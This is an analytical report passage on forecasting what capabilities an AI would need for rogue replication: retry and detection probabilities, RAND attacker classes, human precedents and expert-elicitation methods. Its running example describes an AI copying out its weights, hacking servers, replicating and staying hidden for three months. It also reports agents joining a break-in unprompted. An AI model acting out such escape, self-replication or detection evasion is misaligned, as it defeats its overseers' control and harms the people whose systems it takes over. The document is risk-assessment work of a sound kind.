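So far we have assumed that one failure ends the plan. If the AI can try again, it can be much less reliable. With a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts and a 90% chance in 22.

Attempts by the same model are rarely independent, though. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks close to its 50% horizon, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help mainly with the mixed third, so even unlimited attempts might raise GPT-5's success rate only from about a half to two thirds.

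Using several different models helps more, because they fail at different tasks. METR calculated a horizon of about 10 hours for an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent on each task, compared with less than three hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone. The comparison favors the imaginary agent because it uses the luckiest result for each task, chosen after the fact. A real AI would have to recognize which attempt had worked.

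It would also have to avoid getting caught. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success, a 30% chance of detection, which ends everything, and a 60% chance of failing harmlessly. Let P be the chance that the AI eventually succeeds. After a harmless failure the AI is back where it started, so

P = 0.1 + 0.6P

P = 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25

Unlimited attempts raise the chance of success from 10% to only 25%, and the first five attempts already bring it to 23%. In general,

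P = chance of success / (chance of success + chance of detection)

where both chances are per attempt. An AI that succeeds in 10% of attempts can therefore reach 80% overall if its chance of detection is 2.5% or less. For a plan that allows retries, an estimate of how often the AI succeeds is of little use without an estimate of how often its failures go unnoticed. The formula also assumes that nobody learns anything between attempts. Defenders who study a failed break-in can make the next one harder, and an AI that studies it can do better next time.

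Many copies of the AI can try at once, but this helps only if detecting one copy doesn't stop the rest. Suppose ten copies each make one attempt with the odds above. If a single detection ruins the whole plan, including any attempt that succeeded, the plan works 2% of the time. If a detection stops only the copy that caused it, at least one copy succeeds 65% of the time.

In the running example, the plan can survive more mistakes once a copy is outside the developer's network. Before then, one alarm may lead the developer to cut off every copy on its network. Afterwards, the owner of a hacked server can delete the copy on it without affecting the others. Suppose each copy outside has a 60% chance of making another copy before it loses its machine, and both copies then have the same odds. The descendants of a single copy will die out two thirds of the time. If ten copies start independently,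 all ten lines will die out only about 2% of the time, so an unreliable AI can still become a persistent population. This assumes that defenders remove copies one by one. If they find a trace that all the copies share, they may be able to remove them together.

### Errors the AI can repair

An AI can also continue after a mistake by noticing and fixing it. If the AI that goes wrong at 5% of steps repairs four out of five of its errors, only 1% of steps end in failure, and its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%.

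Humans seem to be good at this. People attempting METR's tasks succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would have given them a success rate of only 0.4% on the 12-hour tasks. (Ord's first paper puts the prediction at 6.25%, but his formula gives 0.4%, which makes the gap between prediction and observation larger.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though a mixture of more and less able people could produce a similar curve.

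Some errors can't be fixed because they expose the plan. An AI that installs the wrong driver on a stolen server can try another, but an AI that sets off an alarm while copying its weights has already alerted the security team. If the fifth error in the calculation above is always of this kind, the AI can achieve at most 82%, however good it becomes at fixing the other four.

The same task can produce errors that expose the AI or errors that don't, depending on the method. If an AI asks an engineer to approve a new backup site, the engineer may simply refuse, and the AI can ask again next month with a better excuse. Analysts therefore need to estimate how often an AI makes exposing errors separately from its overall failure rate. Ordinary benchmarks don't measure this because they score both kinds of failure the same.

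### Which horizon a covert plan depends on

AI agents have become especially good at correcting errors in software that they can test cheaply. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, predicts that by the end of 2026 AIs will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. It predicts a 90% horizon of only hours or days on the same tasks. For comparison, Ord's original model would turn a 50% horizon of one working year into a 90% horizon of almost two months.

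The 50% horizon is so long because the AI can write its own tests and keep changing the program until it passes them. It may make many mistakes, but the tests reveal them and the AI backtracks. In a trial on two projects that would have taken people between 3 and 30 years, AIs completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. They also chose poor priorities, which tests can't correct, and tended to stop before trying serious improvements, so a person had to remind them of the goal and tell them to continue.

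METR found a similar weakness when it added tasks requiring judgment to its suite in November 2026. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A covert plan contains both kinds of work. An AI that intends to break into a server can install the same software on a machine it controls and practise until the attack succeeds. Failed attempts use up only time and computing power, so the relevant horizon is the one for 50% success, or even a lower rate. But the AI can't test whether a security analyst has become suspicious, and it may find out too late to change course. For those parts of the plan, the 90% or 99% horizon is a better guide, and Redwood's long 50% horizon shows very little about whether an AI could manage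 them.

When assessing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR projected that OpenAI's models would have a 50% horizon of less than 20 hours six months later, and thought they would still be very unlikely to manage rogue replication. It argued that an AI evading police and fraud investigators would need to be much more reliable at much more complex operations. Benchmarks may also overstate what AI can do at a given reliability level. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons, estimated from other test scores, with figures from work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The two sets of tasks differ, so the ratios don't measure reliability alone, but a covert plan would probably resemble the messy internal work more than the benchmark tasks.

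Even so, an analyst shouldn't assume that an AI will wait until its plan is reliable. A cautious AI might wait until it is 95% sure of success, but a reckless one might act on a 5% chance. If a hundred reckless AIs made independent attempts, each with a 5% chance, at least one would almost certainly succeed. Low reliability should therefore lower the estimated chance of success per attempt, but it rules out a scenario only if the chance that any attempt succeeds is negligible.

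The running example is a model with secret weights that breaks into servers and replaces the copies it loses. The success rates below are assumptions.

| Task | What a failure usually costs | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights out | Access to the network, for every copy | 80% before detection |
| Break into servers | One target among many | 5% per server |
| Install working copies | Time | 50% per attempt |
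| Replace lost copies | One copy | New copies outnumber losses |
| Keep going for three months | Everything, if the mistake exposes all the copies | 99.75% per day |

The AI can retry the three middle tasks until it succeeds, so this estimate assumes it eventually completes them. Its chance of success then depends on the other two. It gets the weights out 80% of the time and avoids a fatal mistake for 90 days 80% of the time, which gives a 64% chance overall. If the developer had published the weights, the first task would disappear and the chance would rise to 80%, even though the AI would be no more skilled.

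## Using people and organizations as yardsticks

A success rate means little unless it's clear how hard the task is. An AI that breaks into 5% of the servers it tries is impressive if the servers belong to banks, but not if they belong to neglected small businesses. Analysts often specify difficulty by finding a group of people who did, or tried to do, something like the step in question, and setting the requirement at that group's level. The "professional intruder" and "petty fraudster" in the running example are vague yardsticks of this kind.

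To make a yardstick more precise, the analyst records how skilled the people were, how many took part, how much money and time they spent, and what access they started with. The analyst then looks for weaker groups that also succeeded and stronger ones that failed, because a single success shows only that a group of that strength can sometimes succeed under those conditions. A weaker group might also have succeeded, which would make the requirement lower, or the group might have been lucky, in which case succeeding reliably takes more capability.

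### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND, an American research organization, developed a detailed set of yardsticks for *Securing AI Model Weights*, its 2024 report on how attackers might steal an AI model. The report sorts attacks into five classes of *operational capacity* (OC). SaferAI uses the same classes in its models of cyberattacks, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies them to the theft of research ideas.

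| Class | People | Skill | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 | Some limited professional expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| OC2 | 1 | Broadly capable in security | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker working alone |
| OC3 | 10 | Experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Criminal hacking group, or an insider |
| OC4 | 100 | Experienced in hacking, spying and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
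| OC5 | 1,000 | Years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operation of a leading state |

RAND consulted experts on how likely one operation of each class was to carry out each of 38 kinds of attack on an average technology company. They gave a hobbyist a 40 to 60% chance of tricking an employee, and a criminal group more than 80%. They considered it harder to find and exploit a software flaw that nobody else knows about, and gave a hobbyist at most a 20% chance, a lone professional 20 to 40%, and a criminal group 60 to 80%.

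These are the odds for one step, and a theft usually takes several. Suppose a lone professional has to trick an employee (60 to 80%) and then widen the resulting access (40 to 60%). If the steps are independent, the professional succeeds at both 24 to 48% of the time. A criminal group, with more than 80% at each step, succeeds at both more than 64% of the time, which may fall short of the 80% that the running example requires for copying the weights out. The imaginary company in RAND's exercise also has only basic defenses, so the odds would be lower against the ordinary security in the example.

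RAND defined five security levels, each meant to stop attackers of the class with the same number. To steal weights, an AI therefore has to perform at least one class above the security level protecting them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count the measures at level 2 as industry best practice, so ordinary security should stop OC2 attackers but not OC3. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends level 4 for models that could automate AI research, which would raise the requirement to OC5. Google acknowledges that RAND didn't design its scheme for risks of this kind, but uses it as the most useful reference available.

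The mismatch is clearest in OC3. RAND puts ten experienced hackers in the same class as one disgruntled employee because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the employee has far less skill. An AI agent that works inside its developer's network resembles the employee. The developer also put it there, and few human attackers can get an insider into a target company so easily. RAND's experts gave a criminal group at most a 20% chance of planting its own candidate in the company, and gave only the top state operations more than 80%.

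### Thresholds stated as jobs

AI companies often use their own employees as the yardstick. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five. A doubling of the pace of AI progress also meets the threshold if automation plausibly caused it. Google asks whether a model can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

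OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels. A model reaches "High" when its effect equals giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". It reaches "Critical" when it amounts to "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or when it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. This wording may change, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

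Such thresholds are easy to picture but leave a lot unspecified. Google's threshold is close to Anthropic's if "any team" means every team. It is much lower if one team is enough, because an AI might replace a team that speeds up training code long before it could replace one that chooses research directions.

The people in the comparison also change. A research engineer in 2026 works with AI agents, so an AI that equals one has to match a person with AI help. OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing AI with its researchers in 2024. Anthropic does something similar in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The threshold depends on whether a model can replace a scarce specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, whom a well-funded team would have had to recruit if it had only the AI of 2023.

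Nobody has found a good way to test whether an AI matches a human job title. In 2025, Anthropic's policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective assessments than the company would like. Later that month it rewrote the whole policy, and the current version has no entry-level threshold. OpenAI announced in September that it had achieved an "automated research intern" (Fortune, 2026), which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. This definition mostly describes how closely people supervise the system, and a good human intern can do more, such as noticing that the task was the wrong one.

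*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) compares effects instead. It says AI agents automate most of a lab's research and engineering once giving up the agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of the engineers and researchers. Agents can meet this definition without resembling an employee, because their strengths can make up for their weaknesses. But no lab will test this by laying off half its researchers and engineers, so applying the definition also requires judgment. OpenAI's speed criterion has a similar weakness. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, objects that the company never defined a generational improvement, and proposes a limit based on METR's time horizon.

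None of the three companies uses a job title to describe the abilities closest to rogue replication. Anthropic describes them as "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". OpenAI lists abilities such as surviving, replicating, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources, without comparing the model to anyone. The companies probably employ nobody whose job is to do these things, so an analyst who wants a human comparison has to look at criminals.

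### Criminals and cults

The closest human parallel to an AI replacing its lost copies may be Mirai, a malicious program that three young men used in 2016 to take over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other household devices. Restarting a device removed the program, but other infected machines often put it back within minutes, so a very small team could spread a program faster than people got rid of it. Mirai was tiny and needed almost no computing power, whereas a copy of an AI takes up gigabytes and keeps the processor busy. Owners may notice the copy because their machines slow down, as can happen with illegal cryptocurrency miners.

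One yardstick for getting money and passing identity checks is the fraud scheme in which North Korean workers use stolen identities to get remote jobs at American companies. In one case, which reached more than 300 companies, a woman in Arizona kept the company laptops in her home so that the workers would seem to be in the United States. An AI would also need someone with an American address who could handle physical equipment. Because the running example rules out knowing helpers, the AI would have to trick someone into doing this.

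Analysts of mass-casualty weapons often use Aum Shinrikyo as a yardstick. In 1995 the Japanese cult released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. It had plenty of money and university-trained scientists, but its attempts to make biological weapons killed nobody. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold concerns AI that significantly helps people with only an undergraduate science degree. Aum's scientists were better trained than that and still failed with biological weapons, so an AI would probably have to provide more than they knew.

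How much more depends on why Aum failed. If it lacked expert knowledge, an AI could provide that. If the trouble was haste, secrecy or clumsy laboratory work, advice would help less. One case isn't enough to settle the question. A misaligned AI would also have to find people to do the laboratory work.

### Small forces that seized power

Because no criminal group has taken over the world, Kokotajlo's 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* uses three sixteenth-century commanders who conquered large regions with small forces. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports that controlled much of the trade in the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo argued that their technology and strategy were better than their opponents',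 but not enormously so, and that they began with little power and little knowledge of the region. He concluded that an AI in mildly favorable circumstances might do the same.

The Spaniards had a lot of help. Tens of thousands of Indigenous allies fought beside Cortés, smallpox killed many of the defenders, and Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war. An AI could also recruit allies and exploit a crisis, so this doesn't refute Kokotajlo. But the list of required capabilities then has to include the diplomatic skill to win allies, and the forecast has to include the chance of a crisis.

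The Aztecs and Incas also had no warning and nothing comparable to the invaders' horses and guns. Governments today know that AI systems exist, can study them in advance, and have AI systems of their own. Afonso is a better precedent because many of his opponents had cannon and long experience with foreigners. Some of them defeated his attacks on Calicut in 1510 and Aden in 1513.

To use conquests as a yardstick, an analyst needs the success rate among everyone who tried with a similar force. Many people have heard of Cortés, but far fewer have heard of Pánfilo de Narváez, who marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, only four of whom came back. Ten famous successes could come from 20 attempts, which would give a small force an even chance, or from 2,000, which would give it a chance of one in 200.

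In espionage, the bias can go in the opposite direction. RAND points out that most advanced hacking groups remain in a system for years before anyone discovers them, and many national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of top state attacks they knew of had never become public. Counting known cases would therefore make these attacks look rarer and harder than they are. An analyst has to ask how each kind of case comes to light before deciding whether to raise or lower the rate.

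### How an AI differs from a team

In RAND's scheme, each class can do everything that the classes below it can. This assumption is reasonable for organizations, since an intelligence agency that can find secret software flaws can also find someone to open a bank account, but it doesn't hold for AI. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company's Astra model, if properly equipped, could discover unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without step-by-step human help. That probably puts it at the level of a criminal group or above for one of the harder attacks on RAND's list. Yet earlier the same year, models could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting a cloud computer, which an adult with a passport can do in a few minutes. No single class describes the AI, so the analyst has to choose a human group for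 each step.

An AI can also put in far more hours than people can. An OC4 operation has about 100 people working for a year, or some 200,000 hours. A thousand copies running day and night would match that in a little over eight days, even if each worked no faster than a person. Anything one copy learns can go straight to the others, whereas human recruits need training. Copies can also work together. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in in August 2026 and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Nobody had instructed them to target the company, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

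But a thousand mediocre hackers aren't equivalent to one excellent hacker, because extra hours make up for missing skill only when the AI's copies can divide the task or retry it until one succeeds.

People have other advantages that an AI can't make up for with numbers. State operations in OC4 and OC5 have legal cover and can intercept communications, so an AI with the skills of a leading intelligence agency is still not an OC5 attacker. It can't sign a lease in its own name, collect cash, or earn an accomplice's trust over years of meeting in person. An AI needs more skill elsewhere to compensate for these gaps. However, an AI that runs its own copies has no body to imprison, whereas American authorities were able to identify and prosecute Mirai's creators.

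### The bar for each step

The table pairs each step of the running example with a human group. All the entries are stipulations, and the last column assumes that 1,000 copies are already running.

| Step | Bar for one copy | Bar for 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights out | Insider (OC3) | The same, with more risk of an alarm |
| Get money | Petty fraudster | Fraud ring, unless each copy pays its own way |
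| Rent machines | Fraud ring with stolen identities | The same, without leaving a pattern |
| Break into servers | Lone professional (OC2) | Hobbyist (OC1) |
| Break into household devices | Mirai's authors (between OC2 and OC3) | Hobbyist (OC1) |
| Install working copies | Competent system administrator | An administrator who succeeds once and shares the method |
| Stay hidden | State hackers (OC4) | Top state operation (OC5) |
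| Replace lost copies | Mirai's authors (between OC2 and OC3) | Lone professional (OC2) |
| Keep going for three months | Criminal hacking group (OC3) | Lone professional (OC2), if the copies share no trace |

Running many copies of an AI helps most with breaking into servers. Suppose an AI with a hobbyist's skill has a 0.5% chance of breaking into any one server. A single copy would need about 200 attempts on average to succeed, but 1,000 copies that each tried a different server would get into about five on average. The copies share the same blind spots, but the servers differ, so some will have weaknesses that the copies can find.

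Copying the weights out involves only one target. If each attempt has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm, 1,000 independent attempts are almost certain to set one off. The AI would do better to have only one copy of itself try, so having many copies doesn't lower the capability it needs.

Running more copies raises both expenses and potential income. If a copy costs $50 a day to run, 1,000 copies cost $4.5 million over three months, more than four times the budget of an OC3 operation. Each copy could cover its own expenses by earning $50 a day, which takes no more skill than it would for a single copy. But investigators who would ignore one petty fraud are much more likely to notice a thousand in the same style.

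The scenario is as hard as its hardest unavoidable step. A model with secret weights that breaks into servers and replaces its losses must reach OC3 whether it runs one copy or 1,000, because extra copies don't make stealing the weights easier. If the developer has published the weights, a single copy must still reach OC3 because it has to keep going for three months, but 1,000 copies that share no trace need only reach OC2.

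The capability requirement for 1,000 copies applies only once that many are running, which may already be the case inside a developer's network. Fortune reported that OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in August 2026. At that ratio, about 320 researchers would work alongside roughly 1,000 agents. A single copy that escapes the network has to meet the requirement for one copy until it has multiplied.

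## Asking experts what level is enough

Analysts can describe an AI's abilities by comparing it with humans, but someone still has to judge whether that level of ability is enough. An AI with the skills of a criminal hacking group may or may not be able to get its weights out of an ordinary technology company and keep copies running for three months, and nobody can responsibly run the experiment. Analysts therefore use *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from people who know parts of the problem. The nuclear industry has long relied on this method because it has few accidents to count.

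### How a panel works

The analyst starts by choosing the panel. Probably nobody knows enough about every step of rogue replication, so the panel might include people who investigate computer break-ins, people who catch fraud at cloud companies, engineers who run AI agents, and a few *superforecasters*, who have an unusually good record of predicting events on many subjects.

The analyst next defines a few levels of AI ability that the panel can picture. "Highly capable" is too vague, because each member will imagine a different machine. A level could be defined by a human group, a test result or a described piece of work. The analyst then asks, for every level, how likely a model like this would be to succeed if it tried. The question has to state the conditions and specify that the AI tries. Otherwise some members will give a low number because they doubt the AI's skill, and others because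 they doubt that it would want to escape.

In the *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts answer alone, discuss their answers and reasons, and then answer again in private. The analyst combines the second set of answers. The protocol is a variant of the older *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. In each IDEA round, experts give four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. Thinking about both extremes is supposed to make people less overconfident.

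The discussion doesn't have to produce agreement. It should resolve a difference that arose because one member assumed that the AI already had an administrator's password, but a disagreement about how quickly cloud companies notice fraud should remain in the second round.

Suppose five people have finished this process for the running example, a model with secret weights that makes one attempt at rogue replication. The levels are three of RAND's classes of attacker, and for each level the panel assumes the AI matches that class's skill at everything the plan requires. The numbers are invented.

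| Panelist | Lone professional (OC2) | Criminal group (OC3) | Intelligence agency (OC4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| B | 2% | 20% | 60% |
| C | 5% | 30% | 70% |
| D | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| E | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| Median | 5% | 30% | 70% |
| Mean | 12% | 38% | 69% |

The panel still hasn't named a level that is enough. It has given a chance of success at each level, and somebody has to decide how large a chance counts. Going by the median, the AI needs an intelligence agency's skill for an even chance and a criminal group's for a 10% chance, but a lone professional's skill already gives it a 5% chance. The mean would lower the requirement for a 10% chance by a whole class, and only because of panelist E. (Averaging rival probabilities causes more trouble once they have dates attached.)

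### SaferAI's ransomware panel

SaferAI, the risk-modelling group, has published an unusually complete example. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the procedure, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. All nine are cases of misuse, in which human attackers use AI as a tool. For each one the group calculated

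damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

It divided an attack into steps, such as getting into the network and moving around inside it. It estimated the chance of success at each step without AI, mostly from past attacks, and then how AI of various levels would change that chance.

The levels came from two tests, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). For each factor, the panel saw five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, panelists imagined a model that would solve it, and anything easier, more than nine times out of ten, but would usually fail at anything harder. They then estimated, for example, how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to complete a given step.

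SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, in which a criminal group in RAND's third class attacks a small company with ransomware. The scenario had ten factors, so each expert had to give 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, then review them after an online discussion led by superforecasters. The exercise cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. A company that spends billions on training models could easily afford that, but it would have much more trouble finding people who understand both AI and hacking and have weeks to spare.

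As the AI became more capable, the panel expected more damage and became less certain. Its members differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, though this may only be because a probability can't go above 100%. Some answers were odd. One expert estimated an AI-assisted factor at a third of its value without AI, and another gave the same answer for all five levels.

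Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they might if they took the other experts' disagreement seriously. The correlation between the two ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some of the outliers were about as confident as anyone else.

Estimates rose more steeply with difficulty on BountyBench than on Cybench. BountyBench may be the more realistic test, or its five tasks may have covered a wider range. Either way, a different test could have produced a different forecast. Jakub Krys, who co-wrote the study, later acknowledged that some experts had thought the task they were given wasn't really relevant to the step they had to estimate.

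To combine the answers, SaferAI ran a simulation that repeatedly picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values. This can give a different result from averaging the experts' answers for each factor before multiplying. Suppose one expert gives 90% for each of two steps and another gives 10% for each. The chances of completing both are then 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Averaging first would give 50% for each step, and only a 25% chance of completing both.

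### Language models as substitute experts

The other eight scenarios needed thousands more estimates, so SaferAI got them from the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. SaferAI gave the model five personas, one of them a specialist in simulated attacks, and asked each for estimates and reasons. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

On the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound because the quantities are multiplied together. If the numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars per attack were all 70% too low, the total would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 of what it should be, or about one thirty-seventh. The human panel estimated much larger increases in total risk than the model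 did, in places more than ten times larger.

The personas sometimes estimated a smaller effect for AI at a harder task than at an easier one, although the prompt said that a model able to do the harder task could do all the easier ones. They also agreed with each other more than the humans did, as expected given that all five are the same model. A second round of estimates didn't help, so the researchers dropped it. In the espionage scenario, the personas concluded that current AI would slightly hinder a leading state's hackers. Murray and colleagues suspect that the way the model narrowed its ranges partly caused this result, and they advise against using any of the study's exact numbers for decisions.

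SaferAI had earlier compared the model with two groups of human experts and found that it tracked one of them closely, but this doesn't show which group was right. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which tests language models as panels for risk estimation, cites other work in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's. Models may well become good enough to replace human panelists, but forecasting rogue replication raises a further problem, because the model would be estimating what systems like itself could do to escape control.

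### Asking about the outcome directly

A commenter on SaferAI's online summary doubted that multiplying so many narrow answers was worthwhile, and suggested describing a new model to cybersecurity experts in detail and asking how much damage it would do in a year. Experts could then use everything they knew about the model, instead of two test scores. They could also allow for links between the number of attackers, their success and the damage, which SaferAI's formula treats as unrelated. For example, if ransomware becomes very profitable, more criminals will take it up, and if losses grow, companies will spend more on defense.

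Krys replied that panelists had found narrow questions easier to reason about, and that older studies of elicitation supported asking them. Defenders also need to know which steps AI makes easier, and a single total wouldn't show that. But Krys conceded that the benefit of better answers might be lost when the formula combines them.

The commenter was unimpressed by the argument that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. In the commenter's view, experts who agree about every step but disagree about the total must disagree about how the steps fit together, and the organizers' formula conceals this. Krys answered that people who give different totals may have imagined different attacks, and that narrow questions help to prevent this. But Murray and colleagues had themselves warned that narrow questions don't always prevent it. Experts may picture different methods even for a small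 step, and multiplying their answers can then produce an estimate for an attack that makes no sense as a whole.

An analyst can ask both questions and look for contradictions, which SaferAI wanted to do but lacked the resources to do. In the running example, copying the weights out and keeping going each succeed 80% of the time, which gives 64% for the plan. Suppose a panelist accepts both figures but says 30% when asked about the whole plan. The panelist may have thought of an obstacle missing from the tree, in which case the analyst should add it, or may not have noticed that the answers conflict.

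The commenter's argument is the stronger one for misuse when experts know the totals well. Someone who follows ransomware knows roughly what it costs each year and can adjust from there. Nobody has seen a year of rogue replication, so a direct answer about it would rest on much less evidence.

### Why the method hasn't carried over to loss of control

Murray and colleagues intended their method to cover loss of control, and SaferAI planned to apply it there later. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham, Krys and colleagues, 2026) instead took a different approach, concluding that every stage of the quantitative method breaks down for this risk. There is no established way to divide the scenarios into steps that people can quantify, no past catastrophe from which to estimate a rate, and no test of AI systems' inclinations mature enough to rely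 on.

They instead used three qualitative methods, including STPA, to study coding agents inside a generic AI company. One finding was that companies' published rules name someone who may expand an AI's deployment but nobody who may cut it back. These methods are useful for finding weak safeguards, but they don't show what capabilities a catastrophe would require.

Two of the three problems matter less if the question is only what level would be enough. A panel told to assume the AI tries doesn't need to know how often AIs try or how many catastrophes to expect per year, though past cases would help it judge whether a capable AI would succeed. The third problem, the missing list of steps, is more serious. Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence on abilities relevant to loss of control but declined to combine their grades into one overall estimate, because no validated model specifies how the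 abilities combine or whether having all of them would be enough.

A panel's judgment can substitute for such a model, but its members may disagree. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026), participants ranked five scenarios by how much each added to the risk of people losing control. Nearly every scenario received every rank, from most to least risky, from at least one participant. Averaging those rankings would understate how much the participants disagreed.

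### Agreement about capability, disagreement about catastrophe

Panelists may also agree about what AI will be able to do but disagree widely about what would follow. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict. Eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and ten superforecasters, estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029.

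The organizers measured progress by *effective compute*, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. They defined a threefold acceleration as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

The organizers then asked participants to suppose that AI systems had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5. METR concluded that seeing whether AI reaches this level would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. But nearly all the movement came from the superforecasters, and the experts' median hardly changed, which is strange if success at month-long research is strong evidence of acceleration. The experts may already have expected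 AI to succeed at such projects, or individual forecasts may have changed more than the median did, since the person in the middle can be different for each question.

Participants didn't find it very informative to suppose that AI would beat people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, because many already expected this by 2027. When they supposed instead that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the experts among the participants thought acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more skeptical. An analyst who asks about only one of these levels could easily mistake participants' answers about that level for their general view about AI.

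The two groups were much further apart on four extreme events, which included global energy use doubling or halving in a single year. For each event, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Telling them to assume threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates by similar proportions, so the gap remained.

Their written reasons help to explain this. The experts generally took threefold acceleration to mean that *artificial general intelligence* (AI that can do most things people can) had arrived, but the superforecasters were split on this. So the two groups were partly answering different questions, despite the careful definition. The superforecasters also expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes. A clearer description of the AI might remove the first disagreement but not the second, which is about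 the world outside the AI.

### A level that had already arrived

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger study on biological weapons, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the yearly risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

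This level is easy to picture because it refers to a particular test and a particular group of people. But the forecasters expected models to reach it years later than they did. The panel's hypothetical scenario was already partly real, so anyone who used the 0.3% figure as the current risk was using an estimate for a world with weaker AI.

The mistake about timing shows that a panel can be badly out of date about the AI in its own question. Organizers can reduce this problem by testing current models before the first round and giving everyone the results. The mistake doesn't show that the fivefold increase was wrong. Doing well on a troubleshooting test is different from carrying out laboratory work, and the experts may have been right or wrong about how much the test result matters.

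### How the answer sheet changes the answer

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025 and led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organizations took no new measures against AI risks. For "dangerous capabilities", a category that includes deception, hacking and self-proliferation, the average estimate was 21.5% without new measures and 12% if governments and companies took pragmatic measures. For misalignment, the corresponding figures were about 17% and 9%.

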